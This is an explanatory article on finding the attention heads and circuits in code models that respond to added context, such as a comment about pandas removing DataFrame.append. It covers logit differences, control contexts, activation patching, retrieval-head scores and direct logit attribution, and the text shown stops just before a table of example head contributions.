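# Finding the attention heads and circuits that respond to added context in code models

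## Attention heads, circuits and attribution in a code model

A code model is a language model trained mostly on source code, or a general language model that researchers study on code. It continues a program piece by piece, and adding a comment, a test, a definition or a page of documentation to the prompt often changes the continuation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the computations inside such models, look for the internal parts that cause this change. Much of their work is on attention heads, which move information from one place in the prompt to another, and circuits, which are groups of parts that produce a behaviour together. An attribution method scores each part by how much it contributes to the result.

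Take a prompt of a few lines of Python that ends in the middle of an assignment:

```python
import pandas as pd

def add_rows(df, new_rows):
    df = 
```

pandas is a widely used Python library for tables, and `df` is the customary name for a table. The old habit is to finish the line with `df.append(new_rows)`. According to an older reference page from pandas, `append` returned a new table with the rows of both, which is why programmers assigned the result back to `df`. That method no longer exists. The release notes, pandas' *What’s new in 2.0.0 (April 3, 2023)* (2023), list `DataFrame.append()` among the removals and give `concat()` as the replacement, so the line should now read `df = pd.concat([df, new_rows])`. A model that learned from years of older code may well continue with `df` all the same.

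Adding the comment `# pandas 2 removed DataFrame.append` above the unfinished line should change the model's next word from `df` to `pd`. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so the task is to explain how the comment affects the choice between those two words inside the model.

### What added context does to the answers

In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on seven models, all now old. They took prompts from real Python functions, kept the cases in which a model had completed an up-to-date function with a deprecated call, and inserted a comment naming both the deprecated call and its replacement. The share of completions that switched to the replacement ranged from 25.7% for the smallest model, CodeGen-350m, to 97.2% for GPT-3.5. CodeLlama-7B, a seven-billion-parameter code model from Meta, switched in 95.5% of cases, but only 43.3%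 of its new lines matched the original programmer's line. Adding the comment changed the function name much more reliably than it fixed the rest of the line. The task was also easier than the pandas one because the models could copy the right name from the comment, whereas the pandas comment contains neither `pd` nor `concat`.

Added context can also make completions worse. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared completions with and without code from other files of the same project, on 3,000 Java lines from the benchmark RepoBench. CodeLlama-7B completed 290 lines correctly from the current file alone and 374 with the other files added. The net gain was 84 because 227 completions became correct while 143, nearly half of the original 290, became incorrect. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B,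 rose from 844 to 1,052 but still lost 99. Completions counted as correct only if they exactly matched the original line, so some of the lost ones may be acceptable code. Even so, the same kind of context helps on some prompts and hurts on others, which an average over prompts would hide, and the internal parts responsible for the two effects may differ.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* is the most direct study of prompts that contradict what a model has memorised. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries from releases after December 2023 and tested eleven models whose training data ended before then. The changes were 45 deprecations with a recommended replacement, 128 modifications of existing functions and 97 new functions. For each change, a model had to write a short program that used the updated function. The prompt contained either a brief description of the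 update alone or that description and the official documentation.

The researchers scored the programs in two steps. GPT-5 mini first judged whether each program made any attempt to use the update, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels on 91.4% of 1,000 sampled programs. The researchers then ran the programs that passed, with the exact library version installed. With the description alone, 74.64% of programs adopted the update, and 42.55% of those ran successfully. With documentation, the figures were 92.87% and 66.36%. The success rates exclude programs that ignored the update, so they overstate how well the models performed overall. On the 45 deprecations, for example, nine of CodeLlama-7B's programs adopted the replacement from the description alone, and one of them ran successfully. Documentation raised those counts to 39 and 26.

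Adding documentation also sometimes made results worse here. On the 128 modified functions, CodeLlama-13B produced 44 working programs that adopted the update when given only the description, but 17 when given the documentation as well. Ashik and colleagues also sorted the 195 programs that failed to adopt the update even with documentation and instructions to reason first and check the result. The update was missing from 42.1% of them, and 16.4% used only the old function. For instance, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for `numpy.unique_values` in its prompt but called the older `numpy.unique`, the same pattern as with `df.append`.

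Some failures in the study may not be conflicts with memory. Some of the 97 new functions closely resemble an older one, as `numpy.unique_values` does, so a model can fall back on what it has memorised. But in 63% of the cases where a program failed to adopt a new function, it called one that does not exist, which may mean that the model lacked knowledge rather than that its memory conflicted with the context. The documentation was longer than the description and contained usage examples, and the study had no control context of unrelated text with the same length and form. Some of the gain may therefore come from having examples to imitate. The design required models with old training data, so the percentages describe models much less capable than those of 2026.

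### From tokens to logits

None of these results shows where in the model the change takes place. Locating it requires understanding the basic structure of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind all the models above. Most later work builds on the account in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. Tokenizers usually merge a space into the word after it, so an experimenter would end the example prompt at the equals sign and compare the tokens " df" and " pd", each with its leading space. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each position in the prompt then has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it,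 and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds the opposite.

A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, and it is the only place where information can pass from one position to another. The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which takes the vector at a single position, passes it through a large set of nonlinear units and adds the result to the same position. At the last position, here the equals sign, the final vector is a plain sum:

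$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head outputs}) + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} (\text{MLP outputs})$$

The model multiplies this vector by a final matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Real models also rescale the vector before each use, a step called layer normalisation that Elhage and colleagues leave out for simplicity.

Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total gives probabilities. The total cancels when one compares two tokens:

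$$\text{logit}(\texttt{pd}) - \text{logit}(\texttt{df}) = \ln \frac{p(\texttt{pd})}{p(\texttt{df})}$$

This logit difference is a convenient measure of the choice between `pd` and `df`. Suppose it is −2 without the comment and +1.5 with it, so the comment raises it by 3.5. Then `df` is about seven times as likely as `pd` without the comment, and `pd` is about four and a half times as likely as `df` with it.

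### The two jobs of an attention head

A head does two separable things. Its query-key part determines which positions it reads from, and its output-value part determines what it writes as a result. For a head writing at position $i$, the formulas are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad q_i = W_Q x_i, \quad k_j = W_K x_j$$

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

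Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream vectors at the writing position and at a position it may read from, which can only be the same one or an earlier one. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn them into a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$, two shorter vectors of length $d$, often 64 or 128. Their dot product is high when the key fits the query. The index $m$ runs over all the positions the head may read, so the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. $W_V$ extracts a value from each position, $W_O$ converts it into something the head can add to the residual stream, and $h_i$ is what the head finally adds. (The division by $\sqrt{d}$ is standard practice, though Elhage and colleagues omit it, and models also feed in the order of the tokens by various methods.)

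An invented example shows how adding a comment changes the attention weights. Suppose a head at the equals sign has a scaled score of 1 for `df` in the argument list and 0 for `pd` in the import line, with all other tokens ignored. The attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the comment is added and its token `removed` scores 3, that token gets a weight of 0.84, and the other two weights fall to 0.11 and 0.04, although their scores have not changed. Any added text reduces the weights on existing tokens in this way, whether or not it is relevant.

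An attention weight of 0.84 doesn't show how the head affects the answer. If $W_O W_V$ turns the vector at `removed` into one with no bearing on `pd` or `df`, the head has no direct effect on the choice between them. Many heads copy, which means they raise the score of whatever token they read. In a small one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of 12 heads to be copying to a significant degree. A copying head might be enough for the comments Wang and colleagues used, because those contained the replacement. With the pandas comment, a copying head would be more likely to promote `append`. To favour `pd`, a head would have to write something other than what it reads, or the comment would have to make some later head read more from `pd` in the import line.

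### Attention weights, parameters and activations

The word "weight" can be confusing here because it refers to both attention weights and parameters. The model computes the attention weights $A_{ij}$ afresh for every prompt. The entries of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and those of the MLPs, are parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. Engineers usually call these "the weights" too, so "weight attribution" means scoring parameters, not measuring which tokens a head attends to. CodeLlama-7B has about seven billion parameters, and every one has the same value with and without the comment. Activations are the other quantities the model computes as it runs, such as the residual stream vectors, the queries and keys, and the outputs of heads and MLPs, and they change with the prompt.

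So the comment can change the answer only by changing activations and attention weights. The parameters determine how it does so, and a given parameter may matter a great deal for one prompt and hardly at all for the other. Parameter attribution tries to measure how much each parameter matters for a given prompt.

### Circuits and attribution

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The connections matter because later heads use the output of earlier ones. The best-known case is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found only in models with at least two attention layers. An earlier head records at each position which token came before it. The induction head then finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed. The example passes `df` in as an argument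 because, if the prompt had contained the line `df = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")`, an induction head at the second equals sign could have copied `pd` from after the first, with or without the comment. Elhage and colleagues also use "circuit" more narrowly, for the query-key and output-value parts of a single head (its "QK circuit" and "OV circuit").

An attribution is a score that assigns part of an output, or of a change in output, to a component. It means little unless the output, the component and the comparison are specified. In the example, the output could be the logit difference between `pd` and `df`, the component one head at the equals sign, and the comparison the same prompt without the comment. If the comment changes the logit difference by 3.5 and a method attributes 1.2 of that to the head, the head accounts for about a third of the change under that method. Another method may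 well give a different number, because some count only what the head adds directly to the final scores, while others also count its effects through later layers. Two heads that read the same token and write the same thing can also substitute for each other, so each may look dispensable when an experimenter removes one at a time, even if the answer depends on having at least one of them.

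## What counts as a change of context, and how it is measured

A context change is a controlled difference between two prompts for the same continuation. The comment about `DataFrame.append` can be used in at least four kinds of comparison, each isolating something different.

| Contrast | The two prompts in the pandas example | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Context removed | With the comment; without it | Everything the comment brings, including its length |
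| Equal-length control | With the comment; with `# batch 2 reached Warehouse.north` | The content of the comment |
| One fact swapped | `removed` in the comment; `retained` in its place | That single fact |
| Contradicting code | The comment above older code that calls `log.append(entry)`; the same comment above code that calls `pd.concat` | How the model handles a conflict between comment and code |

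A narrower contrast picks out fewer parts of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a text model should complete with "Rome". Comparing it with an Italian version shows where the model represents the language of the prompt. Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, and ignores any part that responds the same way to both landmarks. Swapping `removed` for `retained` in the comment gives a similarly narrow contrast. A head that only copies `append` contributes equally under both versions, so the comparison excludes it. But the comparison also excludes a head that detects comments about pandas, even if the answer depends on it.

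The choice of swap can change which heads an experiment finds. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested this on GPT-2 small, an old text model. The test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had identified three heads that copy the right name into the answer. Changing the second "John" revealed at most one of them, while changing the two names at the start revealed all three with almost every method tested.

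Contradictions have much larger effects than other added text. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement giving the "secret code" of some noun in a long text and asked five small text models for the code. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% when no other statement gave a code for the same noun, and 25% to 52% when at least one did. A comment that disagrees with nearby code may set up a similar competition, although the numbers may not carry over from a synthetic lookup task to programs. This conflict differs from the one between documentation and memory that Ashik and colleagues studied, because both sides are in the prompt, so attention heads can read both.

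### Why deleting the comment misleads

Deleting the comment is the easiest comparison to run and the right first check on whether the comment matters. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) reports that its best translation model chose the right French pronoun in 83% of test sentences when it had the preceding sentences, but the model needed them in only 58%. In the other sentences it got right, its default guess was already correct. Similarly, a prompt on which a code model writes `pd` with or without the comment doesn't show how the comment works.

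Deletion, however, changes too much at once to be a good basis for attribution. Every token after the comment moves to an earlier position, and heads that use position may respond to that shift alone. Any added text also takes attention weight from the other tokens, and deleting it returns that weight. The amount depends on the attention scores of the deleted tokens. Suppose a head gives a relevant token a score of 8. Adding a thousand tokens with a score of 0 lowers the weight on the relevant token from nearly 1 to 0.75, whereas adding a single token that also scores 8 lowers it to 0.5.

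Researchers disagree about how much context length alone reduces performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between a problem and the question about it. Llama-3.1-8B could still repeat 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Scores also fell when the filler was only whitespace, and when the researchers hid the filler from attention but kept the positions it had occupied. On HumanEval, a set of small Python problems, the effect of whitespace was irregular. GPT-4o's score was unchanged at 15,000 tokens and 3.1 points lower at 30,000, while Gemini's was 11.0 points lower at 7,500 and only 1.8 points lower at 30,000.

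Liu disputes what the hidden filler shows. On the secret-code task with 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 96% to 99% with neutral filler visible and 48% to 54% with the same filler hidden. Hiding the text leaves a long gap in the positions, which did not occur in the model's training, so the gap itself may lower the score. Liu did find that 4,096 tokens of whitespace cut the same model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it by 1.6 points. Blank lines and masking are therefore both poor controls for a comment, and ordinary text that doesn't compete with the answer is a better one.

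A ten-token comment is far shorter than this, and its length alone would probably not reduce accuracy, but attribution scores pick up much smaller changes than accuracy does. With larger additions, the effects of length and content are mixed together in the task results themselves. *RepoReasoner* (2026) tested models on predicting a program's output from code retrieved from its repository. Raising the retrieved context from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens lowered Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B's score from 40.4% to 37.8%, while GPT-4.1-Mini improved slightly. The paper attributes the drop to irrelevant noise, which is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of content from that of length because both changed.

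Deletion also causes a problem for activation patching, a method that copies an activation from one run of the model into the same place in another. The method needs a matching position in both prompts, and a run without the comment has no activation for the token `removed`. Researchers sometimes keep the tokens and add random noise to the tokens' vectors instead, but Zhang and Nanda found that this disturbs more than the information of interest. On the sentences about John and Mary, the name-copying heads normally gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise, they divided their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. When one name was swapped for the other, the heads worked as usual, with the names' roles exchanged. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping in text with the same number of tokens, and using noise only where no suitable swap exists.

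Deletion remains common. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses it to attribute an answer to parts of the prompt, not to model components, and notes that a placeholder could replace the deleted text. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses deletion, ranking the heads of text models by how much their outputs change when the most relevant sentence is removed. Some of those heads may respond to the sentence's meaning and others to the shorter prompt, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between them.

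### The example with a control

A control context is added text of the same length and form that should not bear on the answer. For the pandas comment, that means another comment in the same place, with the same number of tokens under the model's own tokenizer. Suppose an experimenter measures these logit differences between `pd` and `df` (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | logit(`pd`) − logit(`df`) | Which token is more likely |
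|---|---|---|
| No comment | −2.0 | `df`, about 7.4 times |
| Unrelated comment of equal length | −1.2 | `df`, about 3.3 times |
| Relevant comment | +1.5 | `pd`, about 4.5 times |

Of the 3.5 shift measured by deleting the relevant comment, 2.7 comes from the comment's content and 0.8 from having any comment at all. Deletion alone can't separate these two effects. The 0.8 could have several causes, such as the change in token positions or an association between commented code and newer code.

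The correction matters more for single heads. Suppose a head contributes −0.3 to the logit difference without a comment, +0.4 with the unrelated comment and +0.9 with the relevant one. Under deletion, the head accounts for 1.2 of the 3.5, but against the control it accounts for only 0.5 of the 2.7. The head is still context-responsive, meaning that its attribution differs between the relevant context and the control, but most of the 1.2 was a response to the presence of a comment. A head that scored 1.2 under deletion and zero against the control would not be context-responsive.

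Several controls are needed, because any one unrelated comment may favour one of the two tokens by accident. A second comment might give −1.6 where the first gave −1.2. Averaging over several comments reduces this risk, and the spread between them shows how large a shift must be to stand out from chance variation.

### Measures of the output

A practical advantage of the logit difference over other measures is that each component adds its own amount to it, apart from the effect of layer normalisation. Anything that raises the logits of `pd` and `df` equally cancels out.

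That cancellation can also hide a real change. If the comment made the model write `df = concat(...)`, as though the file had imported `concat` by name, the logit difference between `pd` and `df` might not move. The measure also does not distinguish a rise in `pd` from a fall in `df`, so Heimersheim and Nanda warn that merely damaging a model can look like success, and they recommend checking the two tokens' scores separately. In the example, an intervention that wiped out all the model's preferences would move the logit difference from −2.0 to 0, more than half of the 3.5, without doing anything specific for `pd`.

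The log-probability of `pd` takes every other token into account:

$$\log p(\texttt{pd}) = \text{logit}(\texttt{pd}) - \log \sum_{t} \exp(\text{logit}(t))$$

The log-probability of `pd` would fall if the prediction shifted towards `concat`, but it changes little once `pd` is already very likely. If `df` is the only rival and the probability of `pd` goes from 0.98 to 0.998, the log-probability rises by only 0.018, while the logit difference rises from 3.9 to 6.2. The log-probability also rises when a component promotes `pd` and `df` together at the expense of all other tokens, even though this doesn't affect the choice between them.

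Plain probability has a similar problem near zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the altered prompt, so a head that worked against that name could lower its probability by at most 0.03. They found both such heads with the logit difference but only one with probability.

Two other measures compare the whole distribution over next tokens. If $P$ is the distribution with the relevant comment and $Q$ the one with the control, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

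$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

and the Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both with their average $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

Both would detect the move to `concat`, but neither gives the direction of a change. If `pd` and `df` are the only tokens, the step from −1.2 to +1.5 has a KL divergence of 0.77, and a comment that pushed equally hard from `pd` to `df` would give the same value. KL divergence also counts irrelevant changes, such as a shift among unlikely tokens, and it depends on which prompt comes first in the formula.

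The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is the same in either order and cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69. Li and colleagues chose it partly for these properties, which make scores from different layers easier to compare. But the upper limit means that large changes of different sizes can get nearly the same score. With two tokens, the divergence is 0.68 when the logit difference shifts from −6 to +6 and 0.69 when it shifts from −10 to +10. For a choice between two known tokens, the logit difference is the best main measure, and it works best with a divergence that detects changes in other tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda also advise computing several measures, and they trust the logit difference most where the measures disagree.

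### Answers of many tokens

The measures above apply to one token prediction at a time, but the completion `pd.concat([df, new_rows])` has around ten tokens, so a researcher has to choose which one to explain. The natural choice is the first token where the two prompts lead to different answers, here `pd` versus `df`. That leaves the rest of the line unexplained, which can go wrong independently, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

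Sarti and colleagues let the model's own predictions choose the tokens. They first generate an answer with the context present. Then they feed that same answer, token by token, to the model without the context, and compare the two predictions at each step. Feeding in the same answer is essential, because two freely generated answers soon diverge and their tokens no longer correspond. One of their scores is the likelihood ratio

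$$\text{LR}_i = \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{ctx}}(y_i) + P_{\text{no-ctx}}(y_i)}$$

where $y_i$ is the answer's token at step $i$. A value of 0.5 means that the context made no difference to that token. They also tried the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, and the KL divergence. In most of their tests they marked a token as context-sensitive if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average for that example. Judged against human annotations, KL divergence did as well as the scores based on a single token's probability, or better.

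In one of their cases, a model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00", and the method traced this error to the time "10:00" in the previous sentence. An experimenter who chose tokens in advance would probably not have checked that one. The same approach could reveal that a comment about pandas changes an argument or a variable name later in the code.

For `pd.concat`, the scores would probably be high at `pd` and low at `concat`, because once `pd.` is in place, a model may well continue with `concat` even without the comment. The low score means only that the comment adds little given the tokens before it. The method in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) also supplies the alternative token for the comparison. For each context-sensitive token, it drops the context, keeps the answer so far, and takes the token the model would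 write next. At the start of the pandas completion, that token would be `df`.

Another option is to score the whole answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the probability of the entire response or of a selected stretch of it, and Li and colleagues sum the Jensen-Shannon divergence over all its tokens. A total can hide where the change happened. If a comment raises the log-probability of `pd` by 2.0 and lowers that of ten later tokens by 0.2 each, the total log-probability does not change. Summed divergences cannot cancel out, but many small, irrelevant differences can outweigh a large one at the token that matters.

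### Two attributions and one difference

There are two ways to attribute the effect of a comment. The first is to attribute the output separately for the relevant prompt and for the control, then subtract the scores. The second is to divide the change in the output among the parts that changed. Again leaving layer normalisation aside, the two methods give the same answer for the direct contributions of whole heads to the logit difference, because those contributions are additive. They can disagree when factors multiply, as they do inside a head.

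Suppose a head puts attention weight $a$ on the comment, and the value it reads there would add $v$ to the logit difference at full attention. The head's contribution from the comment is then $c = a \times v$. If $a$ is 0.5 with both comments, while $v$ is 1 with the control comment and 3 with the relevant one, the contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The attention weight is the same in both prompts, so attributing the change itself gives 0 to attention and 1.0 to the value. Scoring the attention weight in each prompt by what would be lost by setting it to zero gives 0.5 for the control and 1.5 for the relevant comment. Subtracting these scores wrongly attributes the increase of 1.0 to attention.

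It becomes harder when both factors change. Let $a$ rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and $v$ from 1 to 3, so the contribution rises from 0.2 to 1.8:

$$\Delta c = v_0\,\Delta a + a_0\,\Delta v + \Delta a\,\Delta v = 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.6$$

The subscript 0 marks the control prompt. Changing only the attention adds 0.4, and so does changing only the value. The remaining 0.8 is an interaction that appears only when both change. If we start from the relevant prompt instead, returning either factor to its control level removes 1.2, and the two removals add up to 2.4. Subtracting separate attributions credits each factor with the full 1.6. Splitting the interaction equally would bring each factor's total to 0.8, but that split is a convention rather than a fact about the head.

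Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that methods based on a linear approximation omit interaction terms of this kind, and recommends prompts that differ in one key feature. Adding a comment is likely to change both where a head attends and what it reads there. Swapping `removed` for `retained` may leave the attention almost unchanged, and the interaction is then close to zero. The experimenter can check this by comparing the attention weights in the two runs and, if both factors changed, report the interaction separately.

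## Scoring a head by what it reads and what it writes

The simplest way to score attention heads is to save their attention weights and outputs during a forward pass (one run of the model from prompt to logits) on each prompt, without changing anything inside the model. These records show how much a head attends to the added text, whether it copies what it attends to, and how far its output pushes the logits towards the answer. All the experiments in this section used text models, mostly answering questions about a passage, so their numbers may not carry over to code.

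### Attention to the added text

A head's attention to a comment is the sum of its attention weights on the comment's tokens. The shift in attention is the difference between that sum with the relevant comment and with the control:

$$\Delta M = \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}^{\text{relevant}} - \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}^{\text{control}}$$

Here $S$ is the set of the comment's positions and $i$ is the position of the equals sign. If a head puts 0.45 of its attention on the relevant comment and 0.25 on the unrelated one, the shift is 0.20. Comparing with the prompt that has no comment would give 0.45, but much of that only reflects the added text. In a 40-token prompt with a 10-token comment, a head that attends evenly to every token puts 0.25 of its attention on the comment.

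Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, whatever it is. Such a token is called an attention sink. To keep sinks from hiding the rest of the pattern, *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) divides a head's attention to the relevant text by its attention to the whole context, excluding the sink and a window of recent tokens. A head with 0.80 of its attention on the first token, 0.12 on the comment and 0.08 elsewhere scores 0.12/0.20, or 0.6. A head with 0.98, 0.012 and 0.008 in the same places also scores 0.6, although it puts only a tenth as much attention on the comment. In the pandas example, a wide window would also exclude the comment, because it is so close to the unfinished line.

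Even a large shift doesn't show that the head uses the comment, since the head may write nothing that affects the choice between `pd` and `df`. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, summarise two 2019 studies of attention weights. Jain and Wallace found that the weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance, and that they could often change the weights a lot with little effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found that a weight's size helped predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change, predicted it better.

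A common shortcut is to measure the importance of each part of the prompt by averaging the attention weights over all heads. This works for some models and fails badly for others. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, it did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. The reason may be that averaging gives every head the same influence, whether or not it attends to relevant words. In one of their examples, a question about the shortest field goal in a football match, a head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the answer, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words.

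Their remedy, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a piece of text $s$ is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{h} \theta_h \, a_h(s)$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_h$ is a coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and hid a random selection of the source tokens from attention 32 times in each, with every token having an even chance of staying. They recorded the probability of the original answer each time and fitted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining text tracked it. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. Scoring a new answer afterwards takes less than half the time of a single forward pass.

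AT2 did about as well as methods that run dozens of ablations for every new answer, including on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those from the task itself. So attention carries usable information about which text matters, if an experimenter first measures which heads to trust.

AT2, however, scores parts of the prompt, and its coefficients do not measure how much each head contributes to the output. A head that always attends to the right token but writes nothing useful could get a high coefficient, because its attention predicts the effect of hiding that token. AT2's training also hides tokens while keeping their positions, which leaves the gaps that Liu criticised.

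### Heads that copy

The retrieval score adds a condition on the output: the head must attend to the very token that the model generates next. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced it with a test known as needle in a haystack. They inserted a sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that the sentence answers. For each generated token, they checked whether the head's largest attention weight fell on a token inside the needle and whether that token was the same as the generated one. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copied, the score is

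$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

Only about 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold in the models they tested, which are all now old and come from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. Disabling the top 50 heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50%, while disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less. When a model gave a made-up answer instead of finding the needle, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt.

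The same heads did the copying before and after further training. Head scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, such as versions trained for chat or for longer texts, but below 0.1 between different model families. CodeLlama is Llama 2 with further training on code, so it may well have kept Llama 2's retrieval heads, although Wu and colleagues did not test it.

The score works only when the answer appears word for word in the added text. The comments Wang and colleagues used met this condition, but the pandas comment doesn't contain `pd`, so every head that reads it scores zero at that token, even if it contributes to the answer. A head could still score by copying `pd` from the import line, but only if the experimenter counts that line as part of the needle. Code also makes false matches more likely. Wu and colleagues chose needles that the model could not guess,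 whereas `df` occurs several times in the prompt and is the model's default. A head may therefore attend to `df` while other components produce it.

One alternative drops the copying condition. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score a head by the attention that flows from the question to the passages that answer it:

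$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in D^*} A_{ij}$$

Here $q$ is the set of positions in the question and $D^*$ the set of positions in the relevant passages. The method needs labels for the relevant passages but no answers. Using 70 examples from a realistic question-answering task, the researchers selected the top 32 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Only eight of these were also among the top 32 by the copying score. Disabling the newly selected heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Disabling the top 32 by the copying score did much less damage, even though those heads were selected using that kind of test.

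For code completion, the unfinished line could take the place of the question. When Zhang and colleagues use the selected heads to rank passages, they also correct for text that attracts attention whatever the question is, by repeating the measurement with "N/A" as the question and subtracting the result. This changes the question while keeping the passage, whereas using a control comment changes the text above the unfinished line. Both corrections remove attention that is unrelated to how well the text matches the question or unfinished line. But the score still measures only attention, so it cannot distinguish heads that use the relevant text from heads that merely attend to it.

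Both scores average over many prompts and tokens, so they don't show how much the set of active heads changes while a model writes its answer. Lin and colleagues applied the copying test separately at each generated token, with random strings as needles. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were copying at any one token, but 238 copied at least once. Only 28% of the heads active at either of two consecutive tokens were active at both.

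They then generated each token twice, once to find the heads that were copying and once with those heads disabled. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled a similar number from the fixed list of top-scoring heads. Some heads from that list began to copy when the active ones were disabled, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero as the number of disabled heads rose to 20.

That comparison favours the heads chosen token by token, because the experimenters knew which token was about to be copied when they selected those heads. A random string is also an extreme case because the model has to look up every token. In code, the rest of a name is often predictable once it has begun. In a more practical test, Lin and colleagues used five heads to decide which parts of a context the model should see. They compared predicting the best heads at each step with keeping the same five throughout.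 Predicting the heads gave better answers in four of five models, though by a clear margin only in Llama-3.1-8B, and the fixed set did better in Llama-3.2-3B. Even so, heads should have separate scores for `pd` and `concat` in the pandas example, because an average over the whole line could miss a head that matters only at the first token.

### Direct contributions to the answer

Direct logit attribution measures what a head writes. The final matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised final vector. The row for `pd` minus the row for `df` is therefore the direction in which the residual stream must move to favour `pd`. The head's direct contribution is the part of its output that lies along this direction:

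$$c_h = \frac{(u_{\texttt{pd}} - u_{\texttt{df}}) \cdot (g \odot h_i)}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n} \textstyle\sum_{m=1}^{n} x_m^2}$$

Here $u_{\texttt{pd}}$ and $u_{\texttt{df}}$ are the two rows, and $h_i$ is the head's output at the equals sign. The remaining symbols come from the final normalisation, here the common RMSNorm, which divides the final vector $x$, which has $n$ entries, by its typical size $r$ and multiplies each entry by a learned factor in $g$. If $r$ is fixed at its value from the actual run, the contributions of all heads, all MLPs and the original token vector add up exactly to the logit difference, apart from a constant if the model adds a bias to its logits.

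The normalisation complicates comparisons between prompts, because $r$ depends on everything the model has written to the residual stream. Suppose a head's output, before the division by $r$, has a component of 6 along the answer direction in both prompts. If $r$ is 10 with the control comment and 8 with the relevant one, the head's contribution rises from 0.60 to 0.75 even though that component hasn't changed. An experimenter can detect this by calculating both contributions with the same $r$. Removing the head's output would also change $r$, so $c_h$ only approximates how much the logit difference would fall.

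The pandas example shows what these contributions can reveal. Suppose an experimenter measures them for four heads and adds up everything else, including the MLPs (the numbers are again invented):

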